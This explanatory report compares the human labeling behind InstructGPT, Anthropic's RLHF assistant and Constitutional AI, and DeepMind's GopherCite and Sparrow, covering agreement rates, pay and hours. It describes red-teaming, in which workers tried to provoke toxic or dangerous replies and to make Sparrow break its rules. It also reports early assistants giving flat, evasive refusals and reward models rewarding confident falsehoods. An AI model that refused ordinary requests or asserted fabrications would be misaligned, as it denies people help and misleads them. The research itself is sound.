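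Nineteen labelers answered an anonymous survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Americans had made up 45% of respondents in the Reddit project. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The survey found that 53% gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, which Chalkidis mistakenly reports as the share based in Southeast Asia.

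All 19 respondents were glad they had done the task, and 17 agreed that the pay was fair, while the other two were neutral. Six found the work repetitive. The survey does not show what they earned. Geo News' *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power* (2023) profiles Alexej Savreux of Kansas City, one of the labelers thanked in the paper. If the $15 rate also applied to InstructGPT, 20,000 hours would have cost $300,000. However, most respondents were not American, and $15 an hour is worth far more in Manila or Dhaka than in Kansas City.

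OpenAI has published much less about its labelers since then. Chalkidis found no further information on how it hired, selected or trained them for GPT-4 and later models.

### Agreement and the tests on new labelers

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). They call this quite high for such a complex task and compare it with the 73% agreement in the Reddit project, which involved a different task and measured agreement between researchers rather than contractors. OpenAI used agreement with researchers to select the contractors, but the 72.6% measures only how consistent the contractors were with one another, so it would not reveal a shared shortcut like the one suspected in 2019.

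The researchers hired a separate group from the same companies, without a screening test, to judge finished models but not to produce training data. These held-out labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), more often than the screened labelers did. The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that screening made labelers worse. The screening test selected people for sensitivity and agreement with researchers, and a labeler who notices a subtle problem may disagree with colleagues who miss it. The two groups may also have judged different mixes of outputs. Raw GPT-3 often failed to follow the request, so its outputs should be easier to compare with another model's than the outputs of two similar models are to compare with each other.

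The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. This is evidence that the model had not simply learned the preferences of the about 40 people who trained it. The evidence from 2019 was weaker because OpenAI trained and tested its models with the same pool of freelancers.

A second test measured how well reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on. The researchers divided the labelers into five groups that had each produced about the same amount of data. They trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time (±0.4 points) and those of unseen labelers 69.6% of the time (±0.9). An appendix to the paper reverses these figures, which must be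 a mistake, because the models would then have predicted unseen labelers better than the ones they were trained on.

Guessing would be right half the time, so the reward models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing when they moved to new labelers (19.6 of 22.4 percentage points). They also predicted a familiar labeler's choice about as often as two labelers agreed, which suggests that they had learned most of what the labelers had in common. However, all five groups had passed the same screening test and had the same researchers to advise them, so the result is little evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people who would have failed the test or would reject the instructions. OpenAI says that more work is needed to learn how the models perform for broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about the right behavior.

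### 20,000 hours and less than 2% of GPT-3's compute

*Our approach to alignment research*, an OpenAI post from August 2022, puts the total at about 20,000 hours of human feedback. That is about 500 hours for each of 40 contractors, or three months of full-time work. The InstructGPT paper itself doesn't include a figure for labeling time.

The post does not break the total down. Labelers ranked outputs or wrote answers for about 65,500 prompts, including those for validation, so 20,000 hours would average about 18 minutes per prompt. The ranking probably took less, because the total presumably also covers work such as writing prompts and evaluating finished models. For one toxicity test alone, labelers judged the outputs of three models on 1,729 prompts, both with and without an instruction to be respectful.

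Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at 10^15 operations per second.

| Training run (175 billion parameters) | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's original training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| InstructGPT, with reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

The two additional runs together used 1.8% of the computing that went into training GPT-3, which matches OpenAI's statement that the extra training used less than 2%. The figures cover one run of each kind and leave out unreleased experiments. The paper says only that the data collection and all the training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

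OpenAI could use the labels it had paid for in several models, so the amount of labeling did not depend on the size of the model. The researchers trained one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and used it for all three versions of InstructGPT. A larger reward model was less stable to train and would have needed far more computing. The versions that became the default for OpenAI's customers in January 2022 were updated models trained on the same human feedback with a slightly different method.

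### What the labels bought

Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. In 85% of comparisons (±3 points), they chose the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that, for their customers' requests, spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective than building a larger model.

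GPT-3 is a weak baseline, however, because OpenAI had not trained it to follow instructions. When the researchers put a few well-chosen examples in front of each request to GPT-3, labelers preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, down from 85%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score difference fell from about 1.7 to about 0.9, so the examples closed roughly half the gap. Two researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 to find these examples. The improvement also depended partly on the labels, because the researchers used the reward model to choose the best set of examples.

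Labelers chose InstructGPT about 73% of the time over the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, which they preferred to GPT-3 with examples. The rankings and the reinforcement learning based on them therefore greatly improved on training with demonstrations alone.

The researchers also tested whether existing data could replace the labeling. They trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both models did worse than the one trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The public collections consist largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classification and questions with short answers. Such tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up 57%.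 OpenAI had to pay people to judge outputs mainly because most requests had no set answer to check them against.

Customers preferred InstructGPT on average, but some found it much less creative than the original models. OpenAI had not realized this from its tests on public benchmarks.

The requests covered a far wider range than in earlier projects, but OpenAI says that most tasks its customers set "aren't very hard for humans to supervise", unlike finding every flaw in a large program or a scientific paper. Labelers could skip what they didn't understand. At least 96% of the data was in English, and very little involved computer code. InstructGPT nevertheless answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3 and could often follow instructions in other languages, although it sometimes replied in English. Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure these abilities systematically, but considered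 them important because having people supervise every task a model performs would be "prohibitively expensive".

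## Anthropic's assistant, 2022: crowdworkers in open conversation

OpenAI tested InstructGPT's contractors before hiring them and advised them closely afterwards. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, supervised its labelers much more lightly. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), its researchers let crowdworkers decide largely for themselves what counted as a good answer. The researchers picked workers by reading samples of their conversations, and only later measured how often the workers agreed with them.

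### One conversation, about four comparisons

Workers chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the worker wrote a message, the model gave two replies, and the worker chose one. The conversation then continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based task, such as answering a question or editing a document, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, known as red-teaming, they tried to get the model to use toxic language or to help with something like a bank robbery. They then chose the more harmful reply, and the other reply counted as the better one in training.

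Workers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference, so their totals leave out some of the comparisons workers made. They gave the remaining comparisons equal weight.

Unlike InstructGPT's labelers, who often had to guess what a customer wanted, Anthropic's workers wrote the requests themselves, although they were inventing tasks for pay. Anthropic used sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant instead of demonstrations written by workers. It gave the samples to a model, then trained it to behave the same way without them.

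### 162,000 comparisons, mostly from a small group

| Round | What workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Filtered samples | The same model, with a reward model selecting from usually 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | None |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

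The total is about two and a half times the 64,832 comparisons in OpenAI's Reddit project, and represents around 40,000 conversations.

Anthropic began with US workers who held the "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. It also tried the site's general and international workforce, but their work looked considerably worse in spot checks. About 20 people soon produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers reviewed only those people's work.

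Anthropic kept the Mechanical Turk workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and hired others through Upwork after similarly light vetting. The regular group had about 30 workers, half from each site. The Mechanical Turk workers usually made 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons each week. They took on more work, and being paid by the task encouraged them to finish conversations quickly. A larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers did mainly red-teaming, on a less regular schedule.

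### What the workers earned

Bai and colleagues say they tried to pay everyone significantly more than California's minimum wage, but give no rates. They raised the pay per task when workers told them the filtered-sample model was slow to reply, and often paid bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who ran into technical problems.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 red-teaming conversations, held between November 2021 and June 2022 by 324 workers, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. About 50 of the workers produced 80% of the conversations. Only some of the conversations supplied training data for the assistant, because the study also tested other models.

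Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations and could complete at least two such sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 to $19 an hour. The state minimum wage was $15. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. A Mechanical Turk conversation cost $1.50 to $1.90 and took six minutes or less. Each conversation had four comparisons, so a comparison cost about 38 to 48 cents and took at most 90 seconds, including the time to write a message.

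At those rates, all 38,961 conversations would cost $58,000 to $74,000, which fits the study's figure of at least $60,000 for the crowdworkers. Engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. If helpfulness conversations cost the same as red-teaming ones, the assistant's 162,000 comparisons would have cost about $61,000 to $77,000 and taken around 4,000 hours. This is a rough estimate, because helpfulness conversations may have taken longer.

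Paying by the task also encouraged shortcuts. Some red-teamers reused a template that asked for an insulting term, beginning with a given letter, for some group, and changed the letter and the group each time. This let them produce many conversations with little thought. Freelancers in 2019 had similarly been able to work faster by choosing the longest text.

### Judging workers by their writing

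Bai and colleagues guessed that crowdworkers who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge the replies well. Writing was easier to check than choices between replies, since a researcher could skim a few conversations and form an impression.

The usual quality checks need several people to judge the same items. They did not suit open conversation because Anthropic's workers each wrote their own conversations and the models kept changing.

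The researchers tried having workers review one another's choices. Workers who discussed difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores because the better reply was harder to identify, so selecting for agreement would have favored people who asked easy questions. The researchers then considered scoring workers on how well they reviewed other people's conversations, but these scores didn't match the researchers' own spot checks well. This mismatch is weak evidence against the scores, because the spot checks depended on the guess that good writers are good judges.

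The workers' main instructions fitted in a pop-up window, and a linked page gave examples for the helpfulness task. According to that page, workers were to check specific factual claims and be very suspicious of web links, since the model had no internet access and often made them up. Workers still often preferred replies with links that did not work. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking. WebGPT's labelers spent about ten minutes on a comparison that included checking sources, and a worker paid by the conversation would earn less per hour by taking that long.

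### Agreement of 63%

The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 comparisons from the first two rounds. They agreed about 63% of the time, where random choices would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with OpenAI's Reddit and InstructGPT projects. (InstructGPT's published rate is for labelers agreeing with each other, so only the Reddit project offers a direct comparison.)

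With 320 comparisons, chance could move the figure by about five points either way. The researchers also suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model predicted workers' choices several points less accurately on these comparisons than on the full test set.

They defend their approach on the grounds that a large and varied dataset could be worth as much for the money as a smaller one with more checking. They hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for individual errors. This can work if the errors are mostly random. Suppose workers choose the better of two replies 63% of the time. With enough similar cases, the reward model will still learn to score the better reply higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap would be about 0.5:

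ln(0.63 / 0.37) ≈ 0.53

The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as one would expect if training had averaged out some of the workers' errors. It also chose the right answer in 86% of the comparisons Anthropic had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Google researchers had reported an average human score of 75% on the same test.

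Collecting more labels does not correct an error that most workers make. In its three most confident mistakes on that test, the reward model scored the less honest reply higher. In one, it scored a detailed but wrong account of how US presidential elections work well above a reply admitting ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, so the text may have been unlike anything in the training data. But the mistake resembles the workers' preference for replies with invented links.

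### The case for each approach

OpenAI's researchers wanted labelers to apply the researchers' own standard, and the shortcuts of 2019 had given them reason to pay for close supervision.

Anthropic's researchers wanted to test a training method and say that they did not aim to define "helpful" or "harmless", so a worker who disagreed with them had not necessarily made a mistake. A light procedure also let them collect conversations on many more subjects than they could have written guidelines for. The Reddit project offers some support for this approach. Stiennon and colleagues gained nothing by leaving out the labelers who agreed with them least, though they had already screened their workforce.

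Crowdworkers from the pool that had helped to train the finished assistant preferred its replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution, because many of the writers' questions were easy and the conversations often seemed unrealistic. Any preference the workers shared for confident-sounding errors would also have helped the assistant, because the same pool helped to train it and then judged it.

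These results show that RLHF can produce a useful assistant even when agreement is low. It is unclear whether closer supervision would have produced a better one for the same money, because neither company tried both approaches on the same task.

### Weekly rounds

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's replies improve beyond those in its training data, so for the last round Bai and colleagues collected comparisons of replies from their newest models. They trained the best policy they could, let workers talk to it, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. They then trained a new reward model and policy from scratch, and repeated the process roughly every week for about five weeks.

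RLHF tends to make a model's replies less varied, so the researchers offered workers several versions of the model at once. They also let Upwork workers edit a reply. When a worker did so, the researchers used the edited reply and its original as the comparison, instead of the model's two replies. These pairs made up less than 10% of the round.

Anthropic's "iterated online" training is closer to the batched collection that OpenAI adopted after 2019 than to OpenAI's 2019 method. Anthropic collected about 4,400 comparisons a week, fewer than Scale AI had to supply in an hour in 2019. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic finished each training run before workers saw the resulting model, so a careless worker could not affect a run in progress.

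To test whether the newer data was better, Anthropic trained two models for helpfulness with identical settings and the same number of comparisons. One used the 44,000 comparisons from the initial round, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

The weekly rounds may not have been the main source of the extra quality, though it did not come from a larger dataset. The weekly rounds supplied only a third of the second model's data, and the filtered-sample round supplied another third. A fairer test would have compared data from the weekly rounds with an equal amount of filtered-sample data. The researchers also think their workforce probably improved during the project, so the later comparisons may have been more careful.

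Judging responses became harder as the models improved. The final reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time in the initial round, 70% in the filtered-sample round and 67% in the online round.

### How red-teaming taught the model to refuse

The most serious problem with the harmlessness data came from the task rather than from careless workers. The researchers wanted to see how badly the model could behave, so red-teamers chose the more harmful reply at every turn. After the first turn, their conversations contained few good responses to harmful requests. The model could learn from this data what to avoid, but not how to explain an objection or talk someone out of a bad idea.

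Flat refusals scored well on this data and were easy for the model to learn. Some early versions of the assistant recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They planned to have workers choose the best reply in future, but an early attempt had confused workers because they had to provoke harmful replies and then pick the least harmful one.

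The workers were following their instructions, so higher agreement with the researchers would not have prevented any of this. To correct it with human labels, the researchers would have had to collect new comparisons under new instructions.

### Replacing the harmlessness labels

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), Anthropic had a language model make these comparisons instead. The researchers began with a model trained on human helpfulness comparisons. It answered red-team prompts, criticized its own answers according to written principles, and rewrote them. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers, then had it produce two replies to each prompt.

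Another language model received both replies as a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 principles for choosing the less harmful reply. Its probabilities for the two replies became the label. If it gave one reply 70% and the other 30%, the reward model learned to predict that split, whereas a crowdworker's choice would have recorded only which reply was preferred.

| Work | Done by people | Done by a model |
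|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | None |
| Harmlessness comparisons | None | 182,831 |
| Red-team prompts for those comparisons | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for testing the finished models | 18,409 | None |

The method therefore replaced only the human judgments of which reply was less harmful. People still made every helpfulness comparison, wrote the principles and judged the finished models.

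Crowdworkers rated the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels, and the new models almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison between human and model labels was uneven, however. Anthropic had told the crowdworkers in these tests to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The workers who produced the older human labels had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasiveness.

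*Constitutional AI* gives four reasons for developing the method: to use AI to help supervise AI, to eliminate evasive answers, to make the goals of training easier to see, and to save time when those goals change. For example, when some models' replies became too harsh, the researchers could rewrite the principles and generate new labels without hiring anyone. The paper does not list saving money as a reason, although it says AI supervision may be more efficient than collecting human feedback.

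The method saved less human work on the original dataset than one might expect from its 182,831 model-made comparisons. Anthropic reused prompts that red-teamers had written in the same conversations in which they made their choices. Ganguli and colleagues had described fully manual red-teaming as expensive and possibly slow at scale, and *Constitutional AI* still took nearly a quarter of its red-team prompts from their workers.

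## DeepMind's Sparrow and GopherCite, 2022: narrower questions for raters

DeepMind asked its labelers, whom it calls raters, more specific questions than Anthropic asked its red-teamers, who picked the more harmful of two replies and decided for themselves what counted as harmful. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022) describes two labeling jobs for Sparrow, a chatbot that can search the web. In one, raters chose the reply they preferred. In the other, they tried to make the chatbot break a specific rule, such as a ban on financial advice, and judged whether it had.

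Sparrow also took over two questions about evidence from GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers single questions and came out six months earlier.

### GopherCite: two boxes to tick before choosing

GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model, backs each answer with an exact quote from a web page found through Google. For *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues showed raters a question and two answers, each with its quote. Raters ticked "plausible" if an answer was a reasonable reply, and "supported" if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the better answer or declared a tie, and justified the choice in at least seven words. If only one answer had both ticks, they were to choose that one.

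The quotes reduced how much raters had to read. Raters did not open the source page, could not see its address and were not supposed to search the web. For longer questions, an answer with its quote and page title was usually 316 to 1,313 characters long. A pair of answers would therefore be roughly 105 to 440 words, which takes half a minute to two minutes to read at 240 words a minute. WebGPT's labelers, who also worked from quotes but checked answers claim by claim, averaged ten minutes per comparison. Menick and colleagues say that quotes make checking faster, but they do not report the time per comparison or the pay.

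Their training set has 33,242 comparisons, but people rated only 27,425 of them. The other 5,817 came from a public fact-checking dataset, which a program turned into questions with a right and a wrong answer. The researchers rated 50 of these themselves and agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time.

Reading the 27,425 comparisons once would take about 230 to 910 hours, at half a minute to two minutes each. The true range is probably lower, because two-thirds of the comparisons came from a dataset of short factual questions. However, the count includes each comparison only once, with the majority answer, even if several people rated it. If three people rated each one, as in some of the final tests, the total reading time would triple.

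DeepMind also avoided paying people to write demonstrations. The researchers gave the original model a few examples, had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotes, and asked raters which were good. This produced 13,736 usable examples, and the researchers used 5,151 of them for training. Picking out good answers is much quicker than writing them, and WebGPT's demonstrations had taken about 15 minutes each. The method works only if the original model sometimes produces a good answer, which Menick and colleagues note had only recently become possible.

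### Finding 113 raters

The raters came from a crowdsourcing platform. They all lived in the UK, spoke English as a first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the first screening round, 100 people rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. To pass, they had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on each of three questions: whether an answer was plausible, whether it was supported, and which answer was better. Only 24 passed. After three more rounds DeepMind had 113 "super raters", who supplied all the human ratings used for training.

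The first round used 2,000 screening judgments to find 24 people, or about 83 for each person accepted. The screening was worthwhile because DeepMind invited the same people back throughout the project.

The 85% is a pass mark, and the agreement rate on the training data may have been lower. The researchers left out ties, and 20 comparisons are too few to measure a person's reliability well. Someone who agreed with the researchers 75% of the time would still match them on 17 or more of the 20 about 22% of the time on any one question. Passing on all three was harder, but some of the 24 probably passed partly by luck. The 85% is not comparable to the 73% to 77% that OpenAI measured on working labelers.

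Raters also took a short test of four easy examples at the start of each new experiment, with the correct answers explained afterwards. DeepMind discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than three right. About 85% passed.

For some of the final tests, DeepMind recruited people who had not helped to train the model and had six of them rate each item. These raters found the best model's answers to 121 questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum both plausible and supported 67% of the time. Super raters judged answers to 115 short factual questions, where the best result was 80%, compared with 83.5% for reference answers and quotes that people had chosen.

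### Supported answers that are false

Raters can judge a narrow question correctly and still approve a false answer. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as both plausible and supported.

Menick and colleagues measured the problem on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When raters saw the same answers without the quotes, next to a list of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative. The original model, which had not been trained with quotes, scored 21.2%.

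The raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims were untrue. Their instructions said to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, so some of them took "supported" more literally than the researchers intended. The training examples had not covered cases like this. Clearer instructions would help, but requiring the model to quote a source can also make true answers harder to give. For example, the model has trouble saying that Red Bull does not give anyone wings, because few pages deny it.

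### One rule, from instruction to training

Sparrow added conversation to this system, which meant it could insult users, give dangerous advice or pretend to be human. DeepMind wrote rules for Sparrow after studying research on harmful language and consulting experts. The main test covered 18 of these rules.

One of Sparrow's rules was not to offer financial advice. A rater assigned this rule had to try to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, for example by mentioning an inheritance and asking which shares to buy. Raters marked on a scale whether Sparrow had broken the rule, and could say they were unsure. These judgments trained a rule model to estimate whether a reply breaks a given rule. Other raters chose the reply they preferred from several responses to the same message, and those choices trained a separate preference model.

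During reinforcement learning, each reply from Sparrow received a combined score:

reward = preference score + average score over all rules + points for valid, concise replies

The researchers first put the preference and rule scores on a common scale. If Sparrow named a share to buy, the preference model might give it a high score for being helpful while the rule model gave it a low score for financial advice. But the rule scores are averaged across 18 rules, so each one makes up only an eighteenth of the average. Rescaling gives the whole average more weight, but it doesn't give extra weight to the one rule Sparrow broke.

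The researchers reused the raters' conversations in training, cutting them off at random points and having Sparrow continue them. They also had a language model write more hostile questions, so people did not have to invent every attack.

Because the two jobs were kept apart, many of the people who chose between replies had never worked on the rules. Glaese and colleagues suspect that these raters sometimes picked replies that broke a rule without realizing it. The preference model would then have learned to reward replies that the rule model penalized.

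### What the labels achieved

Raters who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the original model broke the rules roughly three times as often.

To measure preference, the researchers showed raters three replies at a time, from the model under test, a version that never searched the web and a version that always did. With only two replies, raters might have always chosen the one with evidence, or always the one without, instead of reading both carefully. The researchers got the best combined results on preference and rule-breaking by using reinforcement learning and also using the reward models to select the best of eight replies. In a separate test on GopherCite's questions, raters preferred Sparrow's answers to GopherCite's 63% of the time.

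DeepMind describes Sparrow's rate of plausible and supported answers, 78%, as a big improvement over its baselines. That figure covers only replies in which Sparrow gave evidence, and Sparrow did not always give evidence when raters thought it was needed. The last column below multiplies the rate of plausible and supported answers by the rate at which Sparrow gave evidence when raters thought it was needed.

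| Model | Gave evidence when needed | Plausible and supported, if it gave evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, choosing when to search | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Original model, always searching | 100% | 61% | 61% |
| Model trained by imitation, best of eight replies | 91% | 76% | 69% |
| Sparrow, best of eight replies | 84% | 78% | 66% |

On this measure, Sparrow is well ahead of the original model when both decide for themselves whether to search, but only slightly ahead of one that always searches, and no better than the model trained by imitation. Always searching also adds unwanted citations to replies such as an answer to "How are you?" The paper describes the 2.8-point margin on the 78% as a 90% confidence interval, but 2.8 points is the standard error for 220 replies, and the 90% margin is about 4.6 points.

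Because supported answers can still be false, some of the authors also fact-checked 200 ordinary conversations, half with Sparrow and half with the original model without search. They rated 82% of Sparrow's factual replies true or mostly true, compared with 63% for the original model. The raters who held the conversations were not trying to trick either model, and the authors warn that questions Sparrow gets wrong are easy to find.

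### Do specific questions produce better labels?

Glaese and colleagues tested part of this claim. They collected 1,078 conversations with the original model, about half of them using a prompt that made it more likely to misbehave. In 538 of the conversations, raters tried to make the model break one specific rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, which listed the specific rules as examples. Other raters then judged every conversation against every rule.

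Raters were more likely to get the model to break a specific rule when they were told to target that rule than when they were given a general one. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which raters targeting the general rule seldom thought of, even though it was on their list. This affects cost because a rule model needs examples of violations. At hypothetical rates of bad financial advice of 10% in targeted conversations and 2% in general ones, collecting 100 examples would take 1,000 targeted conversations or 5,000 general ones.

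The general rule still helped find harms the researchers had not anticipated. At least 19 of the conversations in which people attacked it, or about 3%, revealed a harm that no specific rule covered.

This is good evidence that specific instructions direct raters to the problems researchers want to study. It doesn't show that raters are more consistent when judging whether a specific rule was broken than when judging harm in general. To test that, researchers would have to ask both kinds of question about the same conversations and compare how often two raters agree on each.

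Other results suggest that raters can still disagree a lot on narrow questions. Only 24 of GopherCite's first 100 candidates met the standard, although two of the three questions asked for a simple yes or no. In the original paper, raters judged 67% of GopherCite's answers to the 121 forum questions to be plausible and supported. When the Sparrow team repeated the measurement with the same procedure, the figure was 59%. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance could explain the gap.

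Before seeing a reply, Sparrow's raters also judged whether it would need outside evidence. In 7% of cases they said it would, but Sparrow gave none. After reading the reply, they decided that half of these cases had not needed evidence.

### The cost of a separate question for each rule

Labeling rule by rule requires many more judgments than asking once whether a conversation is harmful. In the experiment with 1,078 conversations, two raters judged each conversation on each rule, and no rater judged more than five rules per conversation, to avoid fatigue. With 18 rules, that would mean 36 judgments and at least eight raters per conversation, or about 39,000 judgments in all. Glaese and colleagues checked every conversation against every rule only in this experiment. Their usual procedure requires far fewer judgments, but a conversation about financial advice may contain an insult that nobody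 records.

Testing also requires many conversations. Measuring an 8% violation rate to within four percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 180. Testing 18 rules separately at that precision takes nearly 3,200, and each new version of the model requires a new set.

DeepMind collected less data for some rules than for others out of concern for the raters' well-being, since the work involves provoking and reading unpleasant text. Training did not reduce violations of five rules, which covered stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. All five were among the rules with less data. The shortage may not be the only reason, because Sparrow could often find a convincing web page to support medical advice or even a stereotype, and DeepMind had not blocked forums from its searches.

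These failures are not visible in the overall rate of 8%. Researchers could find them only because they had recorded which rule each rater was trying to make the model break. With Anthropic's broad comparisons, they would have had to sort the conversations by type of harm afterwards.

Separate rules also reduce the relabeling needed when a rule changes. DeepMind calls its rules preliminary and wants experts and affected groups to help write better ones. If it rewrote the rule on financial advice, it would need new judgments for that rule but could keep the labels for the others. Anthropic could not update its harmlessness labels this way, because each one recorded only which reply was worse overall.

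## The projects compared: labels, hours and cost relative to compute

In the table below, "R" marks a figure the researchers reported, and "D" marks an estimate derived from their figures, sometimes with an assumed reading speed or total.

| Project | Labels and unit | Labelers | Time per label | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari games, 2017 | About 47,000 pairs (D) | Contractors and authors, number undisclosed | 3 to 5 seconds (R) | 39 to 65 (D) |
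| Atari games with demonstrations, 2018 | Up to 91,800 pairs (D) | Contractors, number undisclosed | 4.8 seconds (D) | Up to 122 (D) |
| Reddit and news summaries, 2019 | 60,000 choices among four (R) | Scale AI freelancers, number undisclosed | Undisclosed; 150 seconds to read everything (D) | Undisclosed; about 2,500 to read everything (D) |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 64,832 pairs (R) | About 80 (R) | 111 to 278 seconds (D) | "Thousands" (R); 2,000 to 5,000 assumed (D) |
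| Book summaries, 2021 | About 100,000 pairs and demonstrations (R) | At least 42 (D) | For passages, 1.8 minutes a pair and 6.5 a demonstration (R) | 3,000 to 25,000 (D) |
| WebGPT, 2021 | 21,548 pairs and 6,209 demonstrations (R) | 56 (R) | 10 minutes a pair and 15 a demonstration (R) | About 5,100 (D) |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,207 rankings of four to nine outputs and 12,725 demonstrations (R) | About 40 (R) | About 18 minutes a prompt, all work included (D) | About 20,000 (R) |
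| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 162,000 pairs (R) | About 30 regulars and a larger pool (R) | At most 90 seconds (D) | About 4,000 (D) |
| GopherCite, 2022 | 27,425 pairs (R) | 113 (R) | Undisclosed; 30 to 120 seconds to read (D) | Undisclosed; 230 to 910 to read once (D) |
| Sparrow, 2022 | About 39,000 rule judgments in one experiment (D) | Paid raters | No estimate | No estimate |

The 2019 row covers the labels for one of ten summarization models.

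### More work per label

The number of labels is a poor guide to the amount of work. WebGPT's contractors made fewer than half as many comparisons as the people in the 2017 experiments, but spent roughly 55 to 90 times as long on them in total. Each WebGPT comparison took ten minutes, about 170 times the 3.6 seconds used in the 2017 cost estimate for Atari.

Until 2017, the human time needed per comparison had been falling. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as the earlier experiments they built on, but used less than ten times as much human time, because they showed people clips of a second or two instead of whole runs. Language model projects couldn't save time this way, because a labeler usually has to read all of a text, and sometimes its sources, before judging it.

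Similar label counts can represent different work. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 labels in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues used 64,832 in 2020. Each 2019 label was a choice among four summaries and gave three pairwise preferences, for a total of 180,000. Each 2020 label gave one pairwise preference.

InstructGPT's labelers ranked outputs or wrote answers for about 65,500 prompts, including those for validation. That is 40% more items than in 2017, but the work took OpenAI 20,000 hours in total, 300 to 500 times as many as in 2017. Hours did not rise steadily from project to project. Anthropic collected more pairs than OpenAI had for Reddit summaries or WebGPT, in about a fifth of InstructGPT's hours, because its workers had short instructions and little supervision.

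### Labor against the computing for one training run

For an Atari game in 2017, labor at the US minimum wage cost about $36 and computing about $25, a ratio of 1.4. Calculating a similar ratio for InstructGPT requires an hourly wage and a computing price, neither of which OpenAI has published.

Using the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour makes the result comparable with the one for 2017. The labeler whom Geo News profiled earned $15 an hour, and Anthropic paid its Upwork workers $20.

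The price of a petaflop/s-day depends on how fast a chip works in practice and what it costs to rent. In 2020 the cloud company Lambda estimated the cost of training GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips. It assumed that each ran at 28 teraflop/s (28 trillion operations a second) and cost $1.50 an hour. Nvidia's next chip for this work, the A100, has a peak speed of 312 teraflop/s, and Amazon listed it at about $4.10 an hour. Training runs reach only part of a chip's peak speed. At half of it, the two prices are:

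V100: (1,000 / 28) × 24 hours × $1.50 ≈ $1,290 per petaflop/s-day

A100: (1,000 / 156) × 24 hours × $4.10 ≈ $630 per petaflop/s-day

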